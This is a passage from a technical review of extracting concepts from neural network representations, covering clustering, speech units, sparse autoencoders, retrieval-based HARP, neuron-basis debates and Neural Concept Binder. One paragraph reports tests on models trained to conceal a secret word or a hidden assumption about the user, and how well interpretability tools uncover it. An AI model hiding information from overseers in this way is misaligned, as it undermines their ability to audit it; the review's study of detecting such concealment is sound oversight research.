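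Garg and colleagues also had 14 annotators look at word clouds for 19 film reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guess how the model had classified each one. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's clouds and 54% of the time with those from clustering, which was barely better than chance. The sample was small, and the human study didn't include sparse autoencoders. Four language models also rated each method's concepts on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 meant "fair". CLVQ-VAE scored highest with 1.89, followed by the single-layer codebook (1.82), the sparse autoencoder (1.80) and clustering (1.68). All four averages were below fair.

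The practical case for codebooks is stronger. Yu, Garg and colleagues trained their codebook on 500,000 word vectors in 9 minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. Ward clustering used 229 gigabytes on 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets. It didn't produce better concepts either. In their 12 removal tests, the codebook had the largest effect in seven, k-means in five and Ward clustering in none. Most of the codebook's memory advantage over k-means comes from processing the data in small batches, which some versions of k-means also do. K-means is still a sensible place to start for somebody who just wants a list of candidate concepts from a large body of text.

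### Units of speech

With speech, clustering helps to train networks as well as reveal what they have learned. HuBERT and WavLM, two widely used self-supervised models, learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting cluster numbers for stretches of sound hidden during training.

To train HuBERT, researchers first run k-means on simple acoustic measurements and train a network to predict the cluster numbers. They then cluster the vectors from one of that network's middle layers and train a new network from scratch to predict the new cluster numbers. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, used 100 clusters for the first round and 500 for the second.

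The second network's final layers correlated more strongly with the identity of words and phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and less with the identity of the speaker. A third round strengthened the correlation with words further. Changing the training objective had no comparable effect, and neither did training for longer. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as two rounds of HuBERT still resembled the first-round network. So the change seems to come from the re-clustering.

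It is less clear why the network keeps information about words and discards information about speakers. Huo and Dunbar point out that the original acoustic measurements already reduce differences between voices, and that every training recording has only one speaker. People chose measurements designed for recognising speech, even though no human labelled the sounds.

A trained speech model produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. To get discrete units, researchers run k-means on these vectors and replace each one with the number of its cluster. A second of speech becomes a string of 50 numbers, beginning, for example, 17, 17, 17, 203, 203. A language model can train on these strings much as it would on text.

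The standard check is phone purity, where a phone is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun". Only the scoring requires transcripts aligned with the recordings. For each unit, researchers find the phone it most often coincides with and count how many of the unit's 20-millisecond frames contain that phone. They then divide the sum of these counts by the total number of frames. If 80 of unit 17's 100 frames contain "s", and 60 of unit 203's 100 frames contain "ee", the phone purity for the two units together is 140/200, or 70%. This measure corresponds to what Lorello and Lippi call non-ambiguity; they use "purity" for a different property. A phone can be spread over dozens of units without lowering the score.

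In *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025) measured phone purity at each layer of several HuBERT-style models. In nearly all of them, purity rose from the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-late layers and sometimes dipped at the end. The pattern was much the same with 100, 500 and 1,000 clusters. Higher purity did not always mean better transcription. One of their models had a slightly higher peak than a standard HuBERT, but after further training to transcribe speech it got 13.4% of words wrong, compared with 11.9% for HuBERT.

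Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, mapped WavLM's units onto phonemes and found that most units specialise. Units for "s", "f", "m" and silence were especially clear, and similar vowels tended to share units. English has about 40 phonemes, so 500 clusters give around 12 units per phoneme. *Improved Intelligibility of Dysarthric Speech using Conditional Flow Matching* (2025) cites earlier work that describes the units as "sub-phonemic events", which is more accurate than calling them phonemes. For example, one unit might cover the start of a "t" and another its release.

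### Whether clusters or representations limit word discovery

Words are closer than phones to what most people mean by a concept, but they are harder to find because speech has no spaces between words. Even with help, unsupervised systems produce word lists with many mistakes. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised Lexicon Learning from Speech Is Limited by Representations Rather Than Clustering*, asked where these mistakes come from.

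They made the task easier by giving every system the true start and end of each word. The data were 5.4 hours of English audiobooks with 40 speakers and 8,006 different words. Each system had to sort the spoken words into about 8,006 clusters, ideally one for each different word. Word purity works like phone purity, by counting the items in each cluster that match its most common word. The V-measure also penalises a system for splitting one word over several clusters.

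| Representation of each spoken word | Clustering method | Purity (%) | V-measure (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average WavLM vector | k-means | 88.4 | 83.6 | 281 |
| Average WavLM vector | Ward | 89.5 | 84.1 | 433 |
| Average WavLM vector | Graph | 89.6 | 90.3 | 484 |
| Full sequence of WavLM vectors | Graph | 89.3 | 89.1 | 123,631 |
| Sequence of discrete units | Graph | 83.0 | 88.4 | 1,527 |

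Graph clustering links any two spoken words that are similar enough, then divides the resulting network into groups. No method got above 90% purity. Slabbert and colleagues then ran two controlled experiments, one with ideal clusters and one with ideal representations.

In the first experiment, they started k-means from the correct answer, with one centre at the average of each word's true examples. K-means moved away from it, and purity fell from 100% to 81.5%, below the 88.4% it reached from an ordinary start. In the second, they replaced every example of a word with nearly the same vector, and k-means recovered the lexicon perfectly. Graph clustering on discrete units also moved away from the correct answer and succeeded with ideal representations. They conclude that the representations are the bottleneck.

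The second experiment shows very little, because almost any method will separate "cat" from "dog" if all the examples of each word are nearly identical and the two words differ. The first experiment is more informative. K-means only makes changes that lower its objective, so since it moved away from the correct lexicon, that lexicon must have a higher objective value than the wrong one where it stopped. A better search would not help k-means, because the correct lexicon does not minimize its objective.

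But this is a problem with the representations and the distance measure together. A WavLM vector might contain the information that separates two words, but that information might make up only a small part of the distance between their vectors. BERT's clusters were somewhat similar, since a trained classifier could correctly sort new words that were misplaced when assigned to the nearest average. Training a classifier on labelled examples of the spoken words would help show whether the information is missing from the vectors or has too little effect on the distance. The clustering method also matters for keeping a word's examples together, since changing it alone raised the V-measure from 83.6% to 90.3%.

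The Mandarin results support the conclusion better than either controlled experiment does. With k-means, a WavLM trained only on English gave 63.3% purity, while a HuBERT trained on Mandarin gave 80.5%. Switching from k-means to graph clustering on the Mandarin model added only 2.3 points. "Limited by representations rather than clustering" is a little too strong, but improving the representations would probably help more than improving the clustering.

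### How many clusters

Slabbert and colleagues could set the number of clusters, k, to the true number of words, but usually the true number of clusters is unknown or there isn't one. Two standard methods help choose k. The elbow method plots the k-means objective against k to find the point after which adding clusters reduces it only slightly. In the six-word example, the objective falls from 162 with one cluster to 15 with two and 6 with three, so the elbow is at two. The silhouette method scores each vector by comparing its distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest, then selects the k with the best average score.

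Neither worked reliably on BERT, according to both Dalvi and colleagues and a companion study, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022). Both chose 1,000 clusters by hand, as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. The companion study adds that its results were not sensitive to the choice. The alternative is to let a maximum distance determine the number of clusters, though someone still has to choose that distance. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) tries this as one of its methods for finding word meanings.

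The BERT annotations suggest why there may be no right number of clusters. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters (76%) would still be meaningful if merged. For example, American rock bands and British rock bands would become rock bands. So a much smaller vocabulary would also have consisted mostly of meaningful groups. With data organised like this, choosing k means choosing how specific the symbols should be, which depends on their intended use.

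Scores alone can't determine the right number of clusters either. Purity, like non-ambiguity, generally improves with more clusters, which is why Slabbert and colleagues fixed the number. Prediction scores are biased towards fewer clusters. Labrak and colleagues trained small language models on speech units and found that the prediction error was about 2.1 with 125 units and 4.2 with 5,000. They take this as a practical reason to prefer 1,000 units or fewer. But predicting one of 5,000 units is harder to begin with. Random guessing would give an error of 4.8 with 125 units and 8.5 with 5,000, so the model with 5,000 units improved on guessing by more. Their largest model did about equally well with 125 and 1,000 units, and ran out of memory with more.

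The best evidence for a particular number of clusters comes from testing them on their intended use. When Garg and colleagues varied the size of CLVQ-VAE's codebook on film reviews, 400 entries gave the biggest drop in accuracy after removal. The model used those entries unevenly, and by the paper's measure they were equivalent to about 139 entries used equally. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 raised that figure to only 185. These results hint at a natural size for that task, but they come from only one model and one dataset.

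### Boundaries through continuous variation

Clustering assigns each vector to exactly one cluster, even where the vectors vary smoothly without gaps. For example, if six points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the best split with k = 2 puts a boundary between 3 and 4. With k = 3, the best clusters are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, so 3 and 4 are now together and 2 and 3 are apart. Adding a cluster here moves the boundaries instead of only dividing an existing cluster, as it did in the example with birds and fish. The data give no reason to prefer either set of boundaries.

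Speech is full of this kind of variation because the mouth moves continuously from one sound to the next. Many 20-millisecond frames therefore fall between two phones, and a unit boundary has to cut through them. Slabbert and colleagues measured the resulting loss. Using graph clustering on sequences in both cases, they found that replacing WavLM's continuous vectors with discrete units lowered word purity from 89.3% to 83.0%.

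Discretising also has benefits despite this loss. The discrete version ran about 80 times faster. Discretising also tends to remove information about who is speaking, which is useful if the aim is to find words. Any symbol has to ignore some differences, and the speaker's voice is a good one to ignore. But k-means discards all differences within a cluster, and the drop in purity shows that some of them were useful.

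A softer version can record how close a vector is to several clusters instead of naming only the nearest. This keeps more detail, but the result is another vector, as with the frequencies of Liu's codes.

Assigning each vector to only one cluster causes a different problem when an input has several properties. One of Dalvi and colleagues' examples is a cluster of the first names of German footballers at the start of a sentence. This single symbol combines at least four properties, so a rule about Germans would have to list it along with every other cluster that contains Germans. A clustering method would need 1,024 clusters to separate all the combinations of ten independent yes-or-no properties, and none of those clusters would be the symbol for a single property.

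## Concepts as directions: sparse autoencoders and their rivals

We can give each property its own direction in representation space and treat an input's vector as the sum of several directions. Ten yes-or-no properties then need only ten directions, rather than a separate cluster for every combination, and "German" is the same symbol whether it describes a footballer or a pianist.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

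The simplest directions to try are the neurons, since each neuron is one axis of the space. If one neuron responded only to Germans and another only to footballers, we wouldn't need an extraction method. Early work on image models found some neurons like this, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

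The leading explanation has been superposition. On this account, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons, using directions that overlap slightly. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts.

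Superposition is only one way to explain the observation that neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* gives three others. In one of them, every concept has its own perpendicular direction, but these directions don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several concepts, even though the network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions.

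### The linear picture

The idea that representations are sums of concept directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an input's vector is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

where each d is a concept's direction, each c is how strongly the concept is present, and nearly all the c's are zero for any one input.

Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, with "German" at (1, 0), "footballer" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "musician" at (−0.5, −0.87). It then represents a German footballer as the sum of the first two, (0.5, 0.87). The first neuron is positive for "German" and negative for the other two concepts, so it doesn't stand for any one of them.

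To test a vector for a concept, we can take its dot product with the concept's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A vector for "German" alone scores 1 for "German" and −0.5 for each of the others, which is exactly right if we count negative scores as zero. The vector for a German footballer scores 0.5 for "German", 0.5 for "footballer" and −1 for "musician". This picks out the correct two concepts, but at half strength because the directions overlap. A German who is both a footballer and a musician has the vector (0, 0), the same as somebody who is none of these.

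So this kind of compression works only if few concepts occur together. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and much less overlap between directions, but they depend on the same condition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In practice, researchers have only the vectors and must find both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder learns them together. Its encoder computes the activation of every latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

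z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder's weights W and b, along with the directions, to reduce this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

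The German footballer example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 1, 0) rebuild the vector perfectly, but so do (2, 2, 1), since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Reconstruction error is therefore zero for both. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the total loss is lower for the answer with two concepts.

The penalty also makes every activation a little too small. For an input that is simply "German", an activation of z gives a loss of (1 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 0.95 instead of 1. The TopK version avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. But it applies the same limit to every input, however many concepts the input has.

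Other versions change different parts of the design:

| Version | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gated | Computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero |
| BatchTopK | Applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others |
| Matryoshka | Learns nested dictionaries, to capture both broad and specific concepts |
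| Archetypal | Builds each direction by combining real representations, for stability |

The dictionaries are large. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several versions on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Their dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents, so the smaller ones had 32,768. They set the number of active latents at 64, 128 or 256, less than 1% of the dictionary.

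### How symbol-like the latents are

Latents do well on two of the conditions for a symbol. The same latent can be active on many different inputs, and latents can combine freely, so "German" and "footballer" together describe a German footballer without a separate latent for the combination.

They do less well on discreteness, because an activation is a real number. A rule about Germans needs a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Suppose the encoder for the three toy concepts only takes dot products. A plain German then gets 1 for "German" and a German footballer gets 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude every German footballer. Adjusting W and b can't fully fix this, because no setting gives the right strengths for every input with one or two of the three concepts.

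Zero is the obvious threshold because most activations are exactly zero, and Bhalla and colleagues use it when they need binary latents. But a weak activation could be a faint case of the concept, a related concept or interference from something else. JumpReLU's thresholds are learned, but they are trained to improve reconstruction, so they may not separate cases of the concept from everything else.

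### What sparse autoencoders have found

The method became popular in 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed using it to recover the directions behind polysemantic neurons. The same year, the AI company Anthropic used it to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 latents. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported finding many interpretable latents.

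Sparse autoencoders also worked on images. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves, but the known set had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors among the autoencoders' latents, filling some of these gaps. This is a good result for the method because researchers already had some idea of what was missing. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each responded to fewer kinds of thing.

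The main early criticism was about what the latents leave out. If a language model runs on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original vector, its predictions get worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at one layer usually cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate depends on extrapolating how performance grows with computing power, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve is hard. The loss means that a dictionary can explain most of the variation in the vectors and still miss a lot that the model uses, though it doesn't show that the recovered latents are wrong.

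Bhalla and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders to debug deployed networks and to find possible biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. However, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training the same sparse autoencoder with a different seed can produce very different concepts.

### Clustering differences instead of vectors

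*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) finds concept directions without a sparse autoencoder. It pairs up inputs at random, subtracts one representation in each pair from the other, and clusters the differences with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept direction. The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who treated concepts as differences.

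Subtraction helps because it cancels whatever two inputs share. In the toy network, a German footballer minus another footballer is (0.5, 0.87) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1, 0), which is the direction for "German". A German musician minus another musician also gives (1, 0). The two differences therefore fall in the same cluster, although the footballers and musicians are far apart. Most random pairs differ in several ways, so the method relies on simple differences recurring often enough to form clusters.

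Some differences are near zero for most inputs and very large for a few. These tend to dominate k-means and produce near-duplicate clusters, so Cornet and colleagues give them less weight, in inverse proportion to their skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is). The user has to choose only one number, how many concepts to extract.

They compared the method with six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image, text and audio models, extracting 6,144 concepts in each case. The measure was probe loss. For every labelled attribute, such as the painter of a picture, they trained a tiny classifier on each extracted concept separately and kept the lowest error. The labels were only for scoring. Clustering differences did best among the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, with an average rank of 1.65, compared with 2.65 for TopK and 3.20 for Archetypal. These are some of the results, where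 lower is better:

| Model and attribute | Clustered differences | TopK | Archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoV2, objects in photographs | 0.0055 | 0.0096 | 0.0143 |
| CLIP, painters | 0.0119 | 0.0125 | 0.0130 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 0.0665 | 0.0839 | 0.0775 |
| DeBERTa, types of phrase | 0.0143 | 0.0167 | 0.0058 |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer, sounds | 0.0164 | 0.0169 | 0.0169 |

The lead is large on photographs and small on paintings and sounds. On types of phrase in DeBERTa, the Archetypal version won easily.

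When Cornet and colleagues clustered the vectors themselves, with the same weighting, the loss on named entities was 0.1184, much worse than the 0.0665 from clustering differences. This supports the view that clusters of whole vectors mix properties together. But training a TopK sparse autoencoder on differences raised its loss from 0.0839 to 0.1093, so taking differences does not help every method. Without the weighting, clustering differences gave a loss of 0.0841 on named entities, and the directions were far more repetitive.

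A method scores well on probe loss if it has one good direction per labelled attribute, but useful concepts that nobody has labelled don't improve its score. Probe loss also doesn't measure sparsity. A direction found by clustering has a nonzero dot product with nearly every input, so clustering doesn't produce a short list of active concepts for each input. Getting symbols would require setting a threshold for all 6,144 directions, because clustering lacks the exact zeros that a sparse autoencoder provides.

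### An agent that looks concepts up

The other rival, HARP, requires no training. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) suggest that a sparse autoencoder may be little more than a compressed record of its training data, and ask whether searching the uncompressed data would work as well. HARP stores 26 million vectors from a language model, each with its surrounding text, and lets a second language model search them.

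HARP's search model sees neither the original input nor its text, only the results of its searches. It works roughly like this:

1. It retrieves the stored vectors most similar to the target and reads the text attached to them.
2. It proposes a theme, such as music, and averages the vectors that fit. It can also subtract the average of some that don't. The result is a concept direction.
3. It removes that direction from the target, as Garg and colleagues did in their removal tests, and searches again.
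4. If the theme has gone from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one. If not, it revises the direction or removes several directions at once.

For the German footballer, removing "German" leaves (0, 0.87). That vector is closer to "footballer" than to either of the other concepts, so the second search should find footballers.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP on Gemma 2 9B with the largest public sparse autoencoder for that model and an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. Each system named five main concepts in the average vector of a passage, for 200 summaries of US bills and 200 Wikipedia paragraphs. A language model scored coverage (how many of the passage's main concepts appeared in the list) and importance (how central the listed concepts were). HARP outperformed the other two systems on both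 measures for both sets of texts, with coverage 1.6 to 1.9 times as high.

The result on bills needs a qualification, because HARP had relevant data that its rivals may not have had. Its original database had so little legal text that its searches missed the subject of the bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents, none of them from the test. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, and it is one, because a sparse autoencoder would need retraining.

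Two further tests covered ten concepts. In the detection test, each system scored passages for the presence of a concept. The figures below give the chance that it scored a passage containing the concept above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. In the harder version, the passages without the concept were all on a related topic.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
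| Detection, all passages | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detection, related passages only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering (out of 2) | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |

The detection scores are striking because the ten concepts came from descriptions of the sparse autoencoder's own latents. An automatic system wrote those descriptions, so some of the failure may be due to bad descriptions rather than bad latents. In the steering test, Balasubramanian and Feizi added each concept's direction to the model's vectors as it generated text, and a judge scored whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. HARP's score of 0.20 out of 2 is ten times higher but still poor.

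The last tests used models that conceal information. The results were mixed, although the paper's abstract describes HARP as the winner. When a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle recovered the word or a close relative 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the sparse autoencoder 51%. HARP was best at identifying which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, with 94%, compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for the sparse autoencoder.

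HARP is a strong way to find out what is in a particular vector, but it is less clearly a way to get symbols, because it builds new concepts for each target. It might find "fisheries" in one bill and "fishing policy" in another, with slightly different directions, and nothing in the method makes these the same token. The concepts also depend on which themes the searching language model can recognise. A sparse autoencoder does worse on these tests, but it uses the same list of concepts for every target.

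### Whether neurons needed untangling

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped to start the whole approach, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata co-discovered the original example of superposition in an image model, but now argues that this example was a misreading and that researchers can mostly study neurons directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

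Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but kept its size and training data the same. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, while 99–100% of those in the improved version were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

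For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. Some responses that seem unrelated have a shared history. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" during training came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

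Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends partly on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%.

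Two other papers provide some independent support. Nine months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder latents for tracing how a model produces a particular output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

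This is weaker than having one meaning per neuron. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so it is an unambiguous symbol for the next word but not for the topic of the text.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A judge given a written description of a neuron predicted with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado.

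In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model therefore needs an average of thousands of neurons per layer, far more than the 64 to 256 latents that a typical sparse autoencoder uses per token. A description with that many neurons is too long for anybody to use, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

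The two approaches may also apply to different parts of a network. A language model's neurons read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, clean neurons would not make sparse autoencoders redundant, because researchers often train autoencoders on the residual stream. The tests by Bhalla and colleagues and the HARP experiments both used the residual stream.

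### Concepts that form curves

Other critics agree that neurons are the wrong unit but don't think single directions should replace them. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday. A single direction can't represent this cycle, because a straight line would put the first and last days at opposite ends. Representing it as a circle takes at least two dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the model's internal vectors. They found smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved the vector gradually from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the vector's position affects the output, but it's weaker evidence for a curve, since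 gradually replacing one separate direction with another could also change the output smoothly.

A sparse autoencoder can represent such a curve in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole curve, and their activations act as coordinates. In tiling, each latent covers a stretch of the curve, so one might respond to Wednesday and another to Thursday. In dilution, many overlapping latents respond to each point, and no small group accounts for the curve.

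Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in its vectors. On average, these autoencoders needed far more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions, which the researchers classify as dilution. In artificial data where they knew the true shapes, capture worked best when about four latents were active at once. Having fewer active latents broke the shapes into pieces, while having more produced redundant latents.

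How much this matters depends on what the concepts are for. A latent for each day is close to ideal for someone who wants symbols, since a rule about Wednesdays needs only the Wednesday latent. Symbols suit years less well. Most of the sparse autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. "Ends in 9" and "1980s" together identify 1989, but both symbols change in 1990, and nothing in the list of latents indicates that the two years are adjacent. For temperature, any boundary between "warm" and "hot" would be as arbitrary as the k-means boundaries in speech.

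Bhalla and colleagues reply to their own objection by grouping latents after training. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well, it must have kept the curve, so the task is to find which latents belong to it. They record each latent as on (+1) or off (−1) and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here s is the list of on-off values, and the first sum covers every pair of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on. Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be on together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, as latents for Wednesday and Thursday might. Strong links of either sign put latents in the same group.

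The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a new group, for degrees of uncertainty about measurements in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions worked much less well, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. But Bhalla and colleagues compared the measures on only three known curves, with three latents for each, and they describe grouping as a workaround. Some latents also respond to several things, which makes the links less clear.

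HARP is another partial answer. When removing a single direction leaves part of a theme behind, it can remove a subspace of three to five dimensions, which would be enough to hold a circle of weekdays. But it would still treat that subspace as one concept, "days of the week", and a program that needed a concept for Wednesday would have to divide the subspace further.

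## Symbols that reasoning and planning programs can use

A sparse autoencoder run on a picture of a red cube and a green ball might return latents for "red", "green", "cube" and "ball", but the same list also describes a green cube and a red ball. A program that reasons about the picture has to represent which colour belongs to which object. It also has to treat red and green as alternatives, since a cube of a single colour can't be both. A planning program needs symbols that describe a situation well enough to predict what each action will change. Researchers have built systems for both uses by fixing part of the structure in advance and learning the rest in training.

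### Slots, blocks and codes

*Neural Concept Binder* describes a system of the same name (NCB) that divides a picture into objects, and each object into attributes, before looking for clusters. It works in four steps.

First, an encoder represents the picture with several vectors called slots, each meant to hold one object. It scores each patch of the picture against every slot and divides the patch among the slots. If a patch scores 2 for one slot and 0 for another, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of 88% and 12%, so most of that patch goes to the first slot. The encoder then updates each slot using its shares of the patches and repeats the process several times.

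Second, the encoder, an existing model called SysBinder, divides each slot into blocks. Each block has its own small codebook, and the encoder replaces the block's contents with a weighted average of that codebook's entries. This limits what a block can hold, and after training one block may carry mostly shape and another mostly colour. The encoder learns by reconstructing unlabelled pictures, so nobody specifies what each block should hold.

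Third, NCB clusters the vectors that each block produces over many pictures, one block at a time, using HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN. For every cluster, it stores the average vector and some typical examples, all tagged with the cluster's number.

Finally, NCB describes a new object by comparing each of its blocks with the vectors stored for that block and returning the number of the nearest vector. The result is a list such as A3, B1, C7, where the letter is the block and the number is the cluster. A program can use the list to identify which codes belong to the same object, and can use the shared letter to identify A3 and A5 as alternative values for the same block.

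### Codes against continuous vectors

The developers tested NCB on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids with three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. In an easier version, CLEVR-Easy, size and material never change. They trained decision trees to read these properties from the codes, using between 20 and 2,000 labelled examples. The labels served only to score the codes. These are the average accuracies over three training runs, in percent:

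| Pictures and labelled examples | SysBinder's continuous vectors | SysBinder's own codes | NCB's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, 2,000 | 98.9 | 86.2 | 97.3 |
| CLEVR, 200 | 97.6 | 81.1 | 96.8 |
| CLEVR, 50 | 93.3 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| CLEVR, 20 | 79.1 | 49.8 | 88.6 |
| CLEVR-Easy, 20 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 94.2 |

The continuous encoding has 2,048 numbers and NCB's code has at most 16. With 2,000 examples, NCB's codes score less than two points below the continuous encoding. With 20 examples, they score higher, by about 9 points on CLEVR and 29 on CLEVR-Easy. The CLEVR gap is less certain, because the continuous result had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over only three runs.

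The comparison also favors NCB because a decision tree splits on one number at a time, and with 20 examples it will easily find a misleading split among 2,048 numbers. A classifier that combines many numbers might reduce NCB's advantage. Still, anyone who wants to connect concepts to names using a few labels has the same problem, and short codes are a reasonable solution.

The benefit comes from the clustering, not just from having codes. SysBinder already has a codebook for each block, but picking the best-matching entry gave much worse results. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means left accuracy at 97.3% with 2,000 examples but lowered it to 73.5% with 20, below the accuracy of the continuous vectors.

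### Visual Sudoku

To test whether a reasoning program could use the codes, the developers built Sudoku puzzles with pictures in place of digits. For example, each "1" might be a different picture of a yellow sphere. Each puzzle comes with up to ten example pictures per digit. In the main test, 51 of the 81 cells are filled.

A decision tree learns from the example pictures which codes go with which digit, then reads the grid. A standard search program fills in the empty cells. When the developers gave the tree the true attributes instead of codes, the two programs solved every puzzle, even with one example per digit. Failures when using codes therefore come from errors in the codes.

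With ten examples per digit, the system solved about 50% of puzzles using NCB's codes, about 61% using codes from an encoder trained on attribute labels, and none using SysBinder's own codes. These figures understate the quality of the codes, because a single misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. If errors were independent, reading all 51 pictures correctly half of the time would require about 98.7% accuracy per picture, and doing so 61% of the time would require about 99.0%. Puzzles with more empty cells were easier for the system because they had fewer pictures to misread.

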